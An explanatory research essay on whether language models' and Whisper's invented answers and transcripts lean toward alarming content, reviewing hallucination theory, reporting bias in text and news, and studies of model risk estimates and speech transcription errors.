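# Whether and why AI models' invented answers lean toward dramatic or alarming content

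## What the claim says and what would test it

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each by how likely it is to follow what came before. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When a question calls for a fact the model lacks, it often makes one up. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother had a brain scan last week because of his headaches, and she asks what the scan found. The chatbot has no access to the scan, but it answers that the scan showed a small bleed on the left side and that her brother should go back to hospital today.

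A model that invents a scan result could make up a clear scan as easily as a bleed. According to one hypothesis, models favour the bleed because of their training text. Medical journals publish unusual cases, and newspapers report murders more than uneventful days, so a model that imitates this text would reproduce its proportions when it lacks better information. The supposed result is that invented content contains rare, severe or threatening cases more often than they occur in the world.

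This combines two claims, that models' invented answers lean toward alarming content and that they do so because the training text does. The answers might lean that way for some other reason, or the training text might lean toward alarm without the answers doing so. There may also be no lean at all, and people may simply remember the frightening errors.

### Terms

Confabulation is fluent model output, stated as fact, that neither the input nor any reliable source supports. Many papers call it hallucination. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, defines confabulation as confidently presented false content and mentions the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software.

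*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word more narrowly, for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random number that starts the program off. Given identical instructions, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. The paper separates such claims from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contains them. Answers that vary arbitrarily can still be skewed overall, as the throws of a loaded die are.

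The base rate of something is how common it is in the relevant population, before considering the details of a particular case. For the brother, that population is people who have scans for headaches. Using all adults would underestimate the rate of bleeds, and using patients on a neurosurgery ward would overestimate it.

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Researchers have measured it for several kinds of text. It matters here because a model learns from a corpus, which is a very large body of text (or, for speech systems, of audio with captions). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in the corpus, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour, for example through human ratings of its answers or through written principles.

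### Why a model guesses at all

Some of the guessing results from the pretraining objective. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model that predicts text well must invent facts at a certain rate, even if every sentence in its training data is true. The proof applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

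Suppose a corpus contains a great many facts like that, some of them repeated and some appearing once. The share that appears exactly once is a good estimate of how much of the next batch of text will consist of facts that the corpus lacks altogether (the estimate goes back to Alan Turing). A good predictor has to leave room for those missing facts. More exactly, it has to be calibrated, in the sense in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. But the model has no means of telling true unseen statements from false ones, and there are vastly more false ones. So nearly all the probability that it sets aside for new facts lands on falsehoods. In outline:

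rate of invention ≥ (share of facts that appear once) − (miscalibration) − (small corrections)

The corrections shrink as the corpus grows and as possible falsehoods come to outnumber facts. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, about half of the lunches a calibrated model generates will be wrong.

Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) tested the relationship on models simple enough to control completely. They trained word-pair models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As they raised the share of once-only facts from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the slope a perfectly calibrated model would show, and miscalibration did rise along with the share of once-only facts.

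Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

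Still, invention isn't inevitable in a finished product. The same paper notes that a program that looked answers up in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that because training rewards guessing, we need to explain why models ever stop, rather than why they guess.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead of admitting ignorance because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks, the standard exams developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *Evaluating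 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds an example from OpenAI's own models. On a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Models now differ widely in how often they guess. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) listed results from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek V4 Pro made up an answer to 94% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and GLM-5.2 to 28%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported 4.2% for a Google model on a newer version of the test.

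All of these results concern how often models invent. They leave open which way the inventions lean because of how they are set up. A model could invent scan results at exactly the predicted rate and report only bleeds, or only clear scans. Kalai and Vempala assume that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. In the later proofs, Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with the easier task of sorting valid statements from errors. They draw the errors for that task uniformly at random, so each of the 364 wrong answers for a birthday is equally likely to be drawn. The results also don't take into account how often things happen in the world. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework, explains that a "fact" there is anything the source of the documents can produce, with no further test of truth. Benchmark scoring doesn't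 favor a direction either, since a wrong answer about a bleed gets the same zero as a wrong answer about a clear scan.

### From what happens to what gets written

The usual suggested explanation for why invented answers would lean toward the dramatic is the training data. NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of models producing outputs that approximate the statistical distribution of their training data, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists a bias toward over-represented training data as one cause of hallucination.

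Miao and Kearns's word-pair models show how this would work. Each record ends with a genre followed by a year. After "drama", the model picks a year in proportion to how many training records pair drama with that year, so if most dramas in the records date from the 1990s, most of the years it makes up for dramas will be from that decade too.

Large models are much less transparent, but *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar fallback in one of them, Llama 2 7B. The researchers trained the model further on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge were B half the time and C half the time; in another, all four letters were equally common. On new questions that the model could not answer, its choices drifted toward an even split between B and C in the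 first version and toward an even spread over all four letters in the second. Kang and colleagues call this fallback a "blind guess", meaning the best guess for someone who knows the usual answers but can't make sense of the question. This is decent evidence that training can set the direction of errors. It falls well short of showing that the proportions of diseases in a pretraining corpus do the same, because the experiment changed a small, late stage of training and the answers were letters.

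If the corpus does set the direction, the size of the skew depends on how far the corpus departs from the world, and there is a simple formula for that. Let *p*ᵢ be the real frequency of case *i*, and let *r*ᵢ be the chance that someone writes about any one instance of it. Then the share of the text that goes to case *i* is

*s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all the cases that could have occurred. If people write about everything at the same rate, the *r*s cancel and the text matches the world.

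Suppose a symptom has two possible causes. A rare condition causes 1 case in 1,000, and doctors write up half of those cases. A common condition causes the other 999, and doctors write up 1 in 1,000 of those. Write-ups of the rare condition then make up 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of all cases, and write-ups of the common one make up 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999, so the rare condition's share of the write-ups is 0.0005 / 0.001499, or about 33%. Someone who learned medicine only from these write-ups, and took them for a fair sample, would overestimate how often the rare condition causes the symptom by a factor of more than 300.

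Every one of those write-ups can be accurate, so fact-checking the corpus would not fix this problem. The formula also leaves out repeated coverage and the removal of duplicates. A sensational case may attract ten articles, in which case *r* should be the expected number of articles and can exceed 1. Developers work to remove duplicates from their corpora, which reduces the effect of repeated coverage when the ten articles are near-copies.

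A model that had learned the 33% perfectly would name the rare condition 33% of the time if it picked answers at random in proportion to their probability. If it always gave the likeliest answer, it would name the common condition every time, and the skew would vanish from its output. But if doctors wrote up every instance of the rare condition, its share of the text would be just over 50%, and a model that always gave the likeliest answer would name it every time. Picking the likeliest answer can therefore erase a skew or exaggerate it, depending on whether the alarming case makes up more than half of the text.

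The hypothesis predicts that invented answers will lean toward whatever people like to write about, so they should lean toward alarming content only on subjects where the writing dwells on alarming cases. On some subjects, people prefer to write about good news. For example, companies announce products that work, and a patient who recovers on an unusual diet is more likely to start a blog than one who does not. Rare but dull conditions should also be underrepresented in invented answers, because people write little about them.

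### Other explanations

Suppose that the known errors in some field do look alarming. The corpus is one possible reason, and there are at least four others.

The simplest explanation is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people notice, report or sue over some errors more often than others. Say a model makes 10,000 errors, of which 2% are alarming. If people report half of the 200 alarming errors and one in a hundred of the 9,800 others, there will be 100 reports of alarming errors and 98 of the rest. Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that about half of the model's errors were alarming. This is the same calculation as the text-share formula, with errors in place of illnesses. Journalists and courts pick out unusual chatbot mistakes much as medical journals pick out unusual patients, which is a good reason to distrust any collection of famous cases, however long.

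Cautious post-training could give a model a real lean toward alarm even if its training corpus were perfectly balanced. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for declining to answer, the model guessed at random on questions beyond its knowledge. When there was no penalty for declining, it declined. They observe that training by reward typically teaches a model to respond to unfamiliar questions with whatever action avoids very low scores. In medicine, that action may well be to raise the alarm. If the people who rate answers treat a missed emergency as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best-scoring advice is to seek urgent care whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds about 1%. Caution can also make answers less alarming. For example, a developer that worries about libel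 will train its model to avoid accusing people of crimes.

The wording of the prompt matters too. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, made up more than 60,000 names for things that do not exist and asked six language models about them. When asked whether such a thing existed, the models answered as if it did 16.2% of the time, and this rose to 33.4% when they were asked what it meant, which takes its existence for granted. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% to 73.3% across the models, which were fairly small rather than the best available. Some of the drama can come from the question itself. One of the made-up names is "Delta Air train crash", and any answer that accepts the premise of a question about where that crash took place will describe a disaster. The woman in the opening example asked what her brother's scan "found", which half suggests that there was something to find.

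Another possible explanation is that models pick up storytelling conventions. In fiction, and in a lot of journalism, the details mentioned usually turn out to matter. A character with a persistent cough in the first chapter is usually seriously ill by the last. A model that continues text in the usual way may therefore follow a headache with something serious, even if its training corpus gives roughly the right proportion of serious cases overall. This explanation is hard to distinguish from the corpus hypothesis, since in both cases the model learns the habit from text. One difference is that storytelling conventions should have less effect when the prompt asks for a bare list or a percentage, whereas a distorted sense of what is common should still affect those answers.

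### The three-way comparison

The best available way to separate these explanations is to compare the share of alarming cases in the model's output, in the world, and in the corpus. The output share has to come from all the model's answers to a set of questions, including the dull ones, rather than from a collection of complaints. For the rare condition above, with a world share of 0.1% and a corpus share of 33%, the possible results are as follows.

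| Share in the output | Likeliest reading |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.1% | The output is blander than the world: the model may always give the likeliest answer, or post-training may discourage alarm |
| About 0.1% | No skew |
| Between 0.1% and 33% | A skew, but a weaker one than the corpus has: something partly corrects it, or it has another source |
| About 33% | What plain copying of the corpus predicts |
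| Well above 33% | Something adds alarm beyond the corpus, such as the prompt, cautious post-training or the pull of a story |

These readings are not proof, since a cautious model could produce 33% by accident. Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time, such as by asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions, or by altering the training text and checking whether the output changes to match.

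The harder problem is getting all three numbers. The world share depends on which population is chosen, and nobody has a register of everyone who asks a chatbot about a headache. The corpus share is usually even harder to get. NIST lists the lack of visibility into training data among the reasons these systems' risks are hard to estimate, so researchers use open collections as stand-ins. Jung and Gonen, for example, searched Dolma, an open corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), to check that their made-up names were absent from ordinary text. Without the corpus share, comparing output with the world can still show that a skew exists, but not where it comes from. A list of reported errors alone is not enough to show either.

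## How text departs from the world, and how far models copy it

Researchers were comparing text with the world well before large language models existed, because earlier programs also tried to learn general knowledge from written records. One, a knowledge base called Cyc, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it had records of from that period were famous. Gordon and Van Durme tell that story in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They called this mismatch between text and the world reporting bias, and measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. In descriptions of people, "was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" only 24,000 times.

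Crashes allow a better comparison because there are official counts of them. The last column below shows the number of mentions in the web text divided by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006.

| Vehicle | US crashes, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

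Here, *r* in the text-share formula is the number of mentions per crash. Planes accounted for about 0.002% of these crashes but 23% of the mentions, so the text overstates their share by a factor of about 12,000. The comparison is imperfect because web pages discuss crashes from every year and country, as well as crashes in films, while the crash figures cover one country in one year. But even if this mismatch inflated the result a hundredfold, the text would still overstate the share of plane crashes by a factor of more than 100.

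Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to writers leaving out what readers can take for granted and including what readers will find interesting. Rarity alone isn't enough for something to be written about. A scratch on the left biceps is less common than pregnancy, but hardly anyone mentions one. The bias sometimes favours good news. "Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners, and people wrote about winning an Academy Award over three times as often as about being nominated for one. This fits the prediction that a model copying its corpus would lean toward alarm on some subjects and toward success on others.

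### Deaths and disasters in the news

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. It includes 15 causes, which accounted for 76% of all deaths that year. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from these causes and got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the US that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

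The three outlets differed surprisingly little, given their politics. Acisu (2025), who documented the method under the same title, repeated the searches on more than 200 US news sources and found similar shares, with more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism.

The terrorism ratio is the least trustworthy of these figures because the search counted articles about terrorism in conflicts anywhere, while the death toll covers only the United States. The homicide search also picked up shootings and assaults that killed nobody. Still, with both categories removed, heart disease gets only about 6% of the remaining New York Times coverage but accounts for 29% of the deaths.

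News coverage of disasters and attacks is skewed too, though not only toward the deadliest. In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) matched 27,441 articles in English, Spanish and French to 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. The median event got 13 articles in English, and the most covered got 2,405. Events with more deaths got more coverage, but so did events in richer countries. Cai and colleagues estimate that a disaster in Nigeria would have to kill 10 times as many people as one in Russia to get the same coverage in US news, and a terrorist attack 21 times as many. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines, which killed one person, got 2,617 articles, almost as many as the 2,723 about Cyclone Amphan, which killed 90 people in India.

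A model that copied this coverage would therefore invent disasters that were too deadly on average and set too many of them in rich countries. The second error is unrelated to alarm, so looking for it is a useful way to check whether the corpus is responsible. However, news is only part of a pretraining corpus, and the corpus as a whole may be less skewed than news coverage.

### What models do with the colour of a banana

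The clearest experiments on whether models copy the differences between text and the world concern the colours of everyday objects. Writers seldom call a banana yellow, because readers assume it. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. They then had GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT models, all very small by present standards, complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...", and compared the probabilities the models gave each colour with the ratings and with counts from text. The models' probabilities matched the text counts more closely than they matched the ratings. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, picking the colour that appears most often before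 the object's name in text gives the right answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the best model.

A year later, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the same 521 objects. The table shows their results for three sizes of PaLM, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The last two columns are rank correlations, where 100 would mean the model put the colours in exactly the same order.

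| PaLM size | Right top colour | Agreement with people | Agreement with text counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 43.8% | 52.6 | 62.0 |
| 62 billion | 58.2% | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| 540 billion | 64.9% | 66.2 | 60.1 |

Counting words in books scores 36.3% on this test. On the single-colour objects, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3% and the largest PaLM model 80.8%, both well above the score from counting.

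This is good evidence that a model can be more accurate than the proportions in its training text. But those results depended on prompts that included five worked examples. Without examples, the largest PaLM got only 42.6% right overall, and its ranking of the colours agreed much better with the text counts (66.3) than with people (46.0).

### Why size might help

A corpus contains more information about bananas than how often each colour appears next to the word. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn from longer passages that describe an object's usual colour, or may learn that writers use words like "most" when describing the typical case. Gordon and Van Durme had already pointed out that people imply what is normal without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they usually sleep every day.

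A large corpus often explicitly corrects the skewed picture of causes of death in the news, because it also contains mortality tables, medical textbooks, and many statements that heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States. A program that ranked causes of death only by counting news articles would put murder far ahead of heart disease, while a model that had learned the textbook statement could get the order right. However, it might do so only when the prompt resembles a textbook. The same model could correctly name the leading cause of death when asked, but produce a murder when asked to make up a death for a short story.

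Making a model larger can't correct for information missing from its training data. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models trained on captioned images. People who caption a photograph rarely mention where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge web collection, describe a spatial relation that the image shows. They compared 32 versions of one model, OpenCLIP, that differed in size and amount of training. Scaling up didn't improve answers about position or about before and after, and it barely improved answers about what was absent.

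When Kamath and colleagues trained another model, LLaVA-1.5, on a mixture in which 39% of the examples involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4. The same quantity of ordinary data raised it to only 50.7. They left colours out of their study because those are comparatively easy to learn. "Black" looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse, so a model can learn the colour from one object and apply it to another.

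Written sources probably document the usual outcomes of some everyday risks better than others. Published tables give the share of deaths due to heart disease, but it's much harder to find a written record of what usually happens to a 34-year-old with a headache and a stiff neck who decides to wait until morning.

Even where larger models do better on colours, they may not do better on frightening events. The accuracy scores count only the top answer, so a model that puts yellow first is marked correct even if it gives green a 30% chance. With a headache, the main risk is that a model treats a one-in-a-thousand cause as if it were one in ten. Scoring only the top answer would not reveal this error, because the top answer is usually right.

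Another limitation is that Liu and colleagues compared the models with human judgment, and people judge danger less accurately than they judge the colour of bananas. Our World in Data reports that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although actual crime rates fell a lot over the period. If models moved closer to human opinion as they grew, they would become more accurate about colour but might not become more accurate about crime. Colour tests also can't detect any alarm that comes from cautious post-training, because developers don't train chatbots to be cautious about colour.

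### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Shwartz and Choi repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons on small language models and found that the models overestimated rare events and actions. This is the early result closest to the hypothesis, but it comes from the same generation of models that did so badly on colours.

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested which sentence in each of 1,215 pairs a model rated as more probable. The five models, which ranged from BERT to MPT, almost always gave a higher probability to sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" than to ones like "The laptop bought the teacher". They rated sentences like "The nanny tutored the boy" above ones like "The boy tutored the nanny" less consistently, though still more often than chance. The paper gives reporting bias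 as one reason such knowledge is hard to learn from text, since how often people report events is a poor guide to how often they happen.

An invented brain bleed is unlikely rather than impossible, and these models were worse at telling unlikely events from likely ones than at telling impossible events from possible ones. The result doesn't establish a lean toward alarm, because a model with this weakness could err in either direction, and most of the test sentences are about mundane things like tutoring and shopping.

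*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in 35 newer base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. A harder test in the paper compared a possible but odd sentence with an impossible one whose last word suited the topic. Every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time. For example, models tended to rate it more probable that a car "was given a parking ticket by the brake" than "by the explorer". Larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

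Whether a word fits the subject evidently had a large effect on these models. That could produce alarming answers by a different route from the one in the hypothesis. "Haemorrhage" is more closely tied to "brain scan" than most words for an ordinary result are, so a model might favour it even if the corpus contained the right proportion of normal scans. This is speculation, because the experiment included no such sentences. The models tested were also base models, which most people don't use, and post-training may change how much topical fit matters.

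### Estimates of everyday risks

The obvious test for a current model would be to ask it what share of Americans die of each cause, separately have it make up a thousand deaths, and compare both sets of answers with official statistics and news coverage. None of the recent studies discussed here did this.

The most closely related study is *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can reproduce real distributions in the US population. It draws on ten sources, including national surveys of health and drug use and the FBI's arrest statistics. A typical task is to estimate how many people of a given age have ever used marijuana, or how common diabetes is among people of a given age, sex and weight.

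They elicited the answers in two ways. In the first, they asked "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and looked at the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no". If "yes" had a probability of 0.01 and "no" 0.03, they took the model's estimate to be 25%. In the second, they asked for the probability outright and offered a list of ranges to choose from. The score for each task is roughly

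score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an uninformed guess)

with negative results set to zero. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's percentages and the real ones, weighted by the size of each group. The uninformed guess is either an even split among the answers or, for some yes-or-no questions, a flat 0% or 100%, whichever comes closer to the truth.

On the simpler tasks, the best open models scored an average of 22 out of 100 when researchers inferred a percentage from their answers and 41 when the models had to state one. On tasks that combined several personal traits, the averages were 17 and 33. We would expect higher scores for stated percentages if the text contains correct statistics that a model uses mainly when someone asks for a statistic, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

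OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both since superseded, beat the open models on a subset of 63 tasks, but they didn't do well either. Always answering with the overall population average, regardless of the person's age or sex, would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues note that if they had set that score as the zero point, every model would have ended up close to zero. Web search made no difference to GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero. Post-training also had little effect on the open models' scores, raising some and lowering others.

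These results don't show the direction of the errors. Because the scoring uses absolute differences, a model that overestimates the rate of diabetes by 10 percentage points gets the same score as one that underestimates it by 10. For rare conditions, the size of an error can sometimes show its direction. If 5% of a group has a disease, no estimate can be more than 5 points too low, so any larger error must be an overestimate. One of the easiest tests of the hypothesis would be to check the models' answers on rare conditions and count how many errors are larger than the condition's true rate.

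*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave risk questionnaires to models including GPT-4o and found that their answers showed far more concern than people's about risks to health, safety and morality. The questionnaires covered both how risky an activity seems and how willing one would be to take the risk, and models that showed strong concern on one measure often didn't on the other. The study compared the models' answers with human attitudes rather than accident figures, so their greater concern isn't necessarily a mistake.

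*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found nearly the opposite in a gambling task. Judging by their bets, all of the models treated unlikely outcomes as less likely than they were, and did so more than human players. A model that behaved like this in medicine would dismiss rare diseases too readily. But odds in a game don't come from newspapers, so this is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

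The prompts in Huang, Zhang and colleagues' *CogBias* (2026) describe how vivid events often feel more frequent than they are, which is the error at issue here. But the data for that part of the benchmark test only whether a model's choice between two options changes when the options swap places, which happened in 30% to 66% of cases, depending on the model.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models and found an average estimate of 10.2%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree far more. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, but more expensive models did, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% among the cheapest to 13.2% among the most expensive. The models may agree because they share training text or because developers train them in similar ways. Their agreement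 doesn't make 10% accurate, and because the true rate is unknown, nobody can say whether the estimates are alarmist.

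## Speech transcripts: words nobody said

Invented content is easier to detect in speech transcripts than in answers to questions about risk. If nobody speaks in a recording, the correct transcript is empty, so any words the model produces are invented. Researchers have collected many thousands of these inventions, enough to see what they are usually about.

Most of this work concerns Whisper, a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI released in September 2022. Newer models have overtaken it, but it is still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, puts downloads of one version, large-v3, at about 4.6 million a month.

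### How Whisper turns sound into text

OpenAI trained the first Whisper models on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and whatever transcripts came with it. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper works through a recording in 30-second pieces. An encoder converts each piece into lists of numbers that represent the sound. A decoder, which is a language model, then chooses each word of the transcript based on those numbers, the words already written and, in some settings, the transcript of the previous piece.

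Using a language model helps when speech is unclear. If someone mumbles the end of "a loaf of bread", the decoder can supply "bread". But during silence or noise, the encoder's numbers provide little information, so the most likely next word depends mostly on what transcripts usually contain. On Hugging Face's *Whisper* page, OpenAI similarly suggests that the models mix predicting the next word with transcribing the audio.

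Whisper can report silence with a special no-speech marker, which it learned from some training segments without speech. The standard software discards a segment's text if the marker's probability is above 60% and the decoder gave the words a low average probability. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, point out that this check often fails because the decoder gives a high probability to many of the phrases it invents.

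Models with other designs invent less. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) played 630 clips without speech to 15 models. The eight with a decoder like Whisper's each wrote words for 74% to nearly 100% of the clips. The other seven, which can label moments of sound as blank, wrote words for 2% to 61%, usually short fragments. The models also differ in their training data, so the decoder may not account for the whole gap.

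Radford and colleagues report a small case in which the training data clearly did shape the inventions. Early versions of Whisper tended to add speakers' names that were plausible but almost always wrong. This happened because many of the training transcripts named the speaker, although 30 seconds of audio is rarely enough to identify who is talking. Brief further training on transcripts without speakers' names stopped it.

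### Violent inventions and banal ones

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for alarming transcripts. The researchers ran 13,140 segments of speech, averaging 10 seconds each, through Whisper twice in spring 2023. The segments came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The rest served as a control group. The researchers then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the person had said.

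The researchers found 312 transcripts with invented text, from 187 segments. Of these transcripts, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes, and 13% contained false associations, such as made-up names, relationships or illnesses. Another 8% contained what the researchers called false authority, such as web addresses or phrases typical of a video presenter. Overall, 38% had at least one of these problems. In one example, a speaker said that a boy was going to take the umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people".

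Transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that long pauses are the reason, since 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group. But within each group, the segments with inventions had only slightly more time without voice than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia), so pauses are probably only part of the explanation.

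In 2025, Mateusz Barański and colleagues at AGH University in Kraków ran a much larger test on audio without speech and got very different results. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of their 301,317 recordings of noises and other sounds, and two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of that text.

Later work also found that stock phrases dominate. Zolkepli merged published lists of phrases Whisper had invented into a collection of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, including the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". On 4,421 real recordings without a voice, 53.6% of what Whisper large-v3 wrote exactly matched a phrase in the collection. The collection includes many odd fragments, so this is a loose test for stock phrases.

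These phrases look like captions from online videos, as one would expect from a model that copies its corpus. The model probably learned them from captions that accompany silence or music. Videos often end with music while the caption thanks the viewer, and a model trained on enough of these would learn to write thanks when it is given music. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how common such pairs are, because the corpus isn't public. OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of audio with ordinary transcripts and 4 million hours that an earlier Whisper model had transcribed, so some of its training text may be the earlier model's inventions.

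### Why the two studies differ

The recordings are one reason. On a clip of traffic noise, the decoder has no earlier text to continue, so it produces the most common captions. In the interviews, it had usually just transcribed a sentence that it could continue. The interviewees were talking about their lives, retelling fairy tales or describing the events in a series of pictures, and Whisper's additions often stayed on the subject. After a speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, it added part of a recipe involving softened butter. After another described calling the fire department to rescue a man and a cat, it added a "blood-soaked stroller".

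A story about a rescue can easily turn violent, whether a person or a model continues it. Koenecke and colleagues set out to document harm rather than to test for a skew, so they didn't measure how often violence follows such stories in ordinary speech or in Whisper's training text. They therefore provide only the output share for the three-way comparison.

Even that share is probably too high, because the researchers counted only invented text that changed between the two runs. They acknowledge that this misses inventions that came out the same both times. The missed ones are likely to be stock phrases. If there was one harmless repeated phrase for every invention they counted, the share with violence, sexual content or stereotypes would fall from 19% to 9.5%.

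Whisper's way of choosing words may have made this worse. Radford and colleagues describe a procedure that starts by always picking the most likely word. If the resulting text has a low average probability or repeats itself too much, Whisper tries again with some randomness, and may eventually draw words in proportion to their probability. This fallback could explain why Koenecke and colleagues got surprisingly variable text even with the randomness set to zero. If so, their method selected the random draws, where unusual continuations are most likely to appear, and left out much of the text Whisper produces by picking the most likely word.

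The 19% also covers more than violence. It includes stereotyping, such as a comment that a family waving from a truck was "extremely barbaric", which is offensive but hardly frightening. I expect a count limited to injuries, deaths and threats would be lower, but the paper's main figures don't count these separately.

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer sample of inventions during real speech. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and marked every invented word in the transcripts of seven models, four of them versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia. Because they compared each transcript with the audio, they caught repeated phrases too. All seven models invented text, and on average a model's ten most common invented phrases made up 55% of its inventions. These phrases were very dull, such as "you", "thank you", "okay" and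 "good". All seven models also invented "ahead" and "question", which an operator says when inviting the next caller to speak, so here too the inventions seem to suit the occasion.

Invented words can do harm even when they are dull. Barański and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the severity of each invention, and it classed more than a quarter of each model's inventions as severe. But "severe" meant that the invention contradicted or changed the meaning of what the person had said, so an invented "yes" could qualify, and an invented profit could be rated as severe as an invented murder. The study also used clips from the recordings on which the models disagreed most, so its results don't measure how often models invent words in everyday use.

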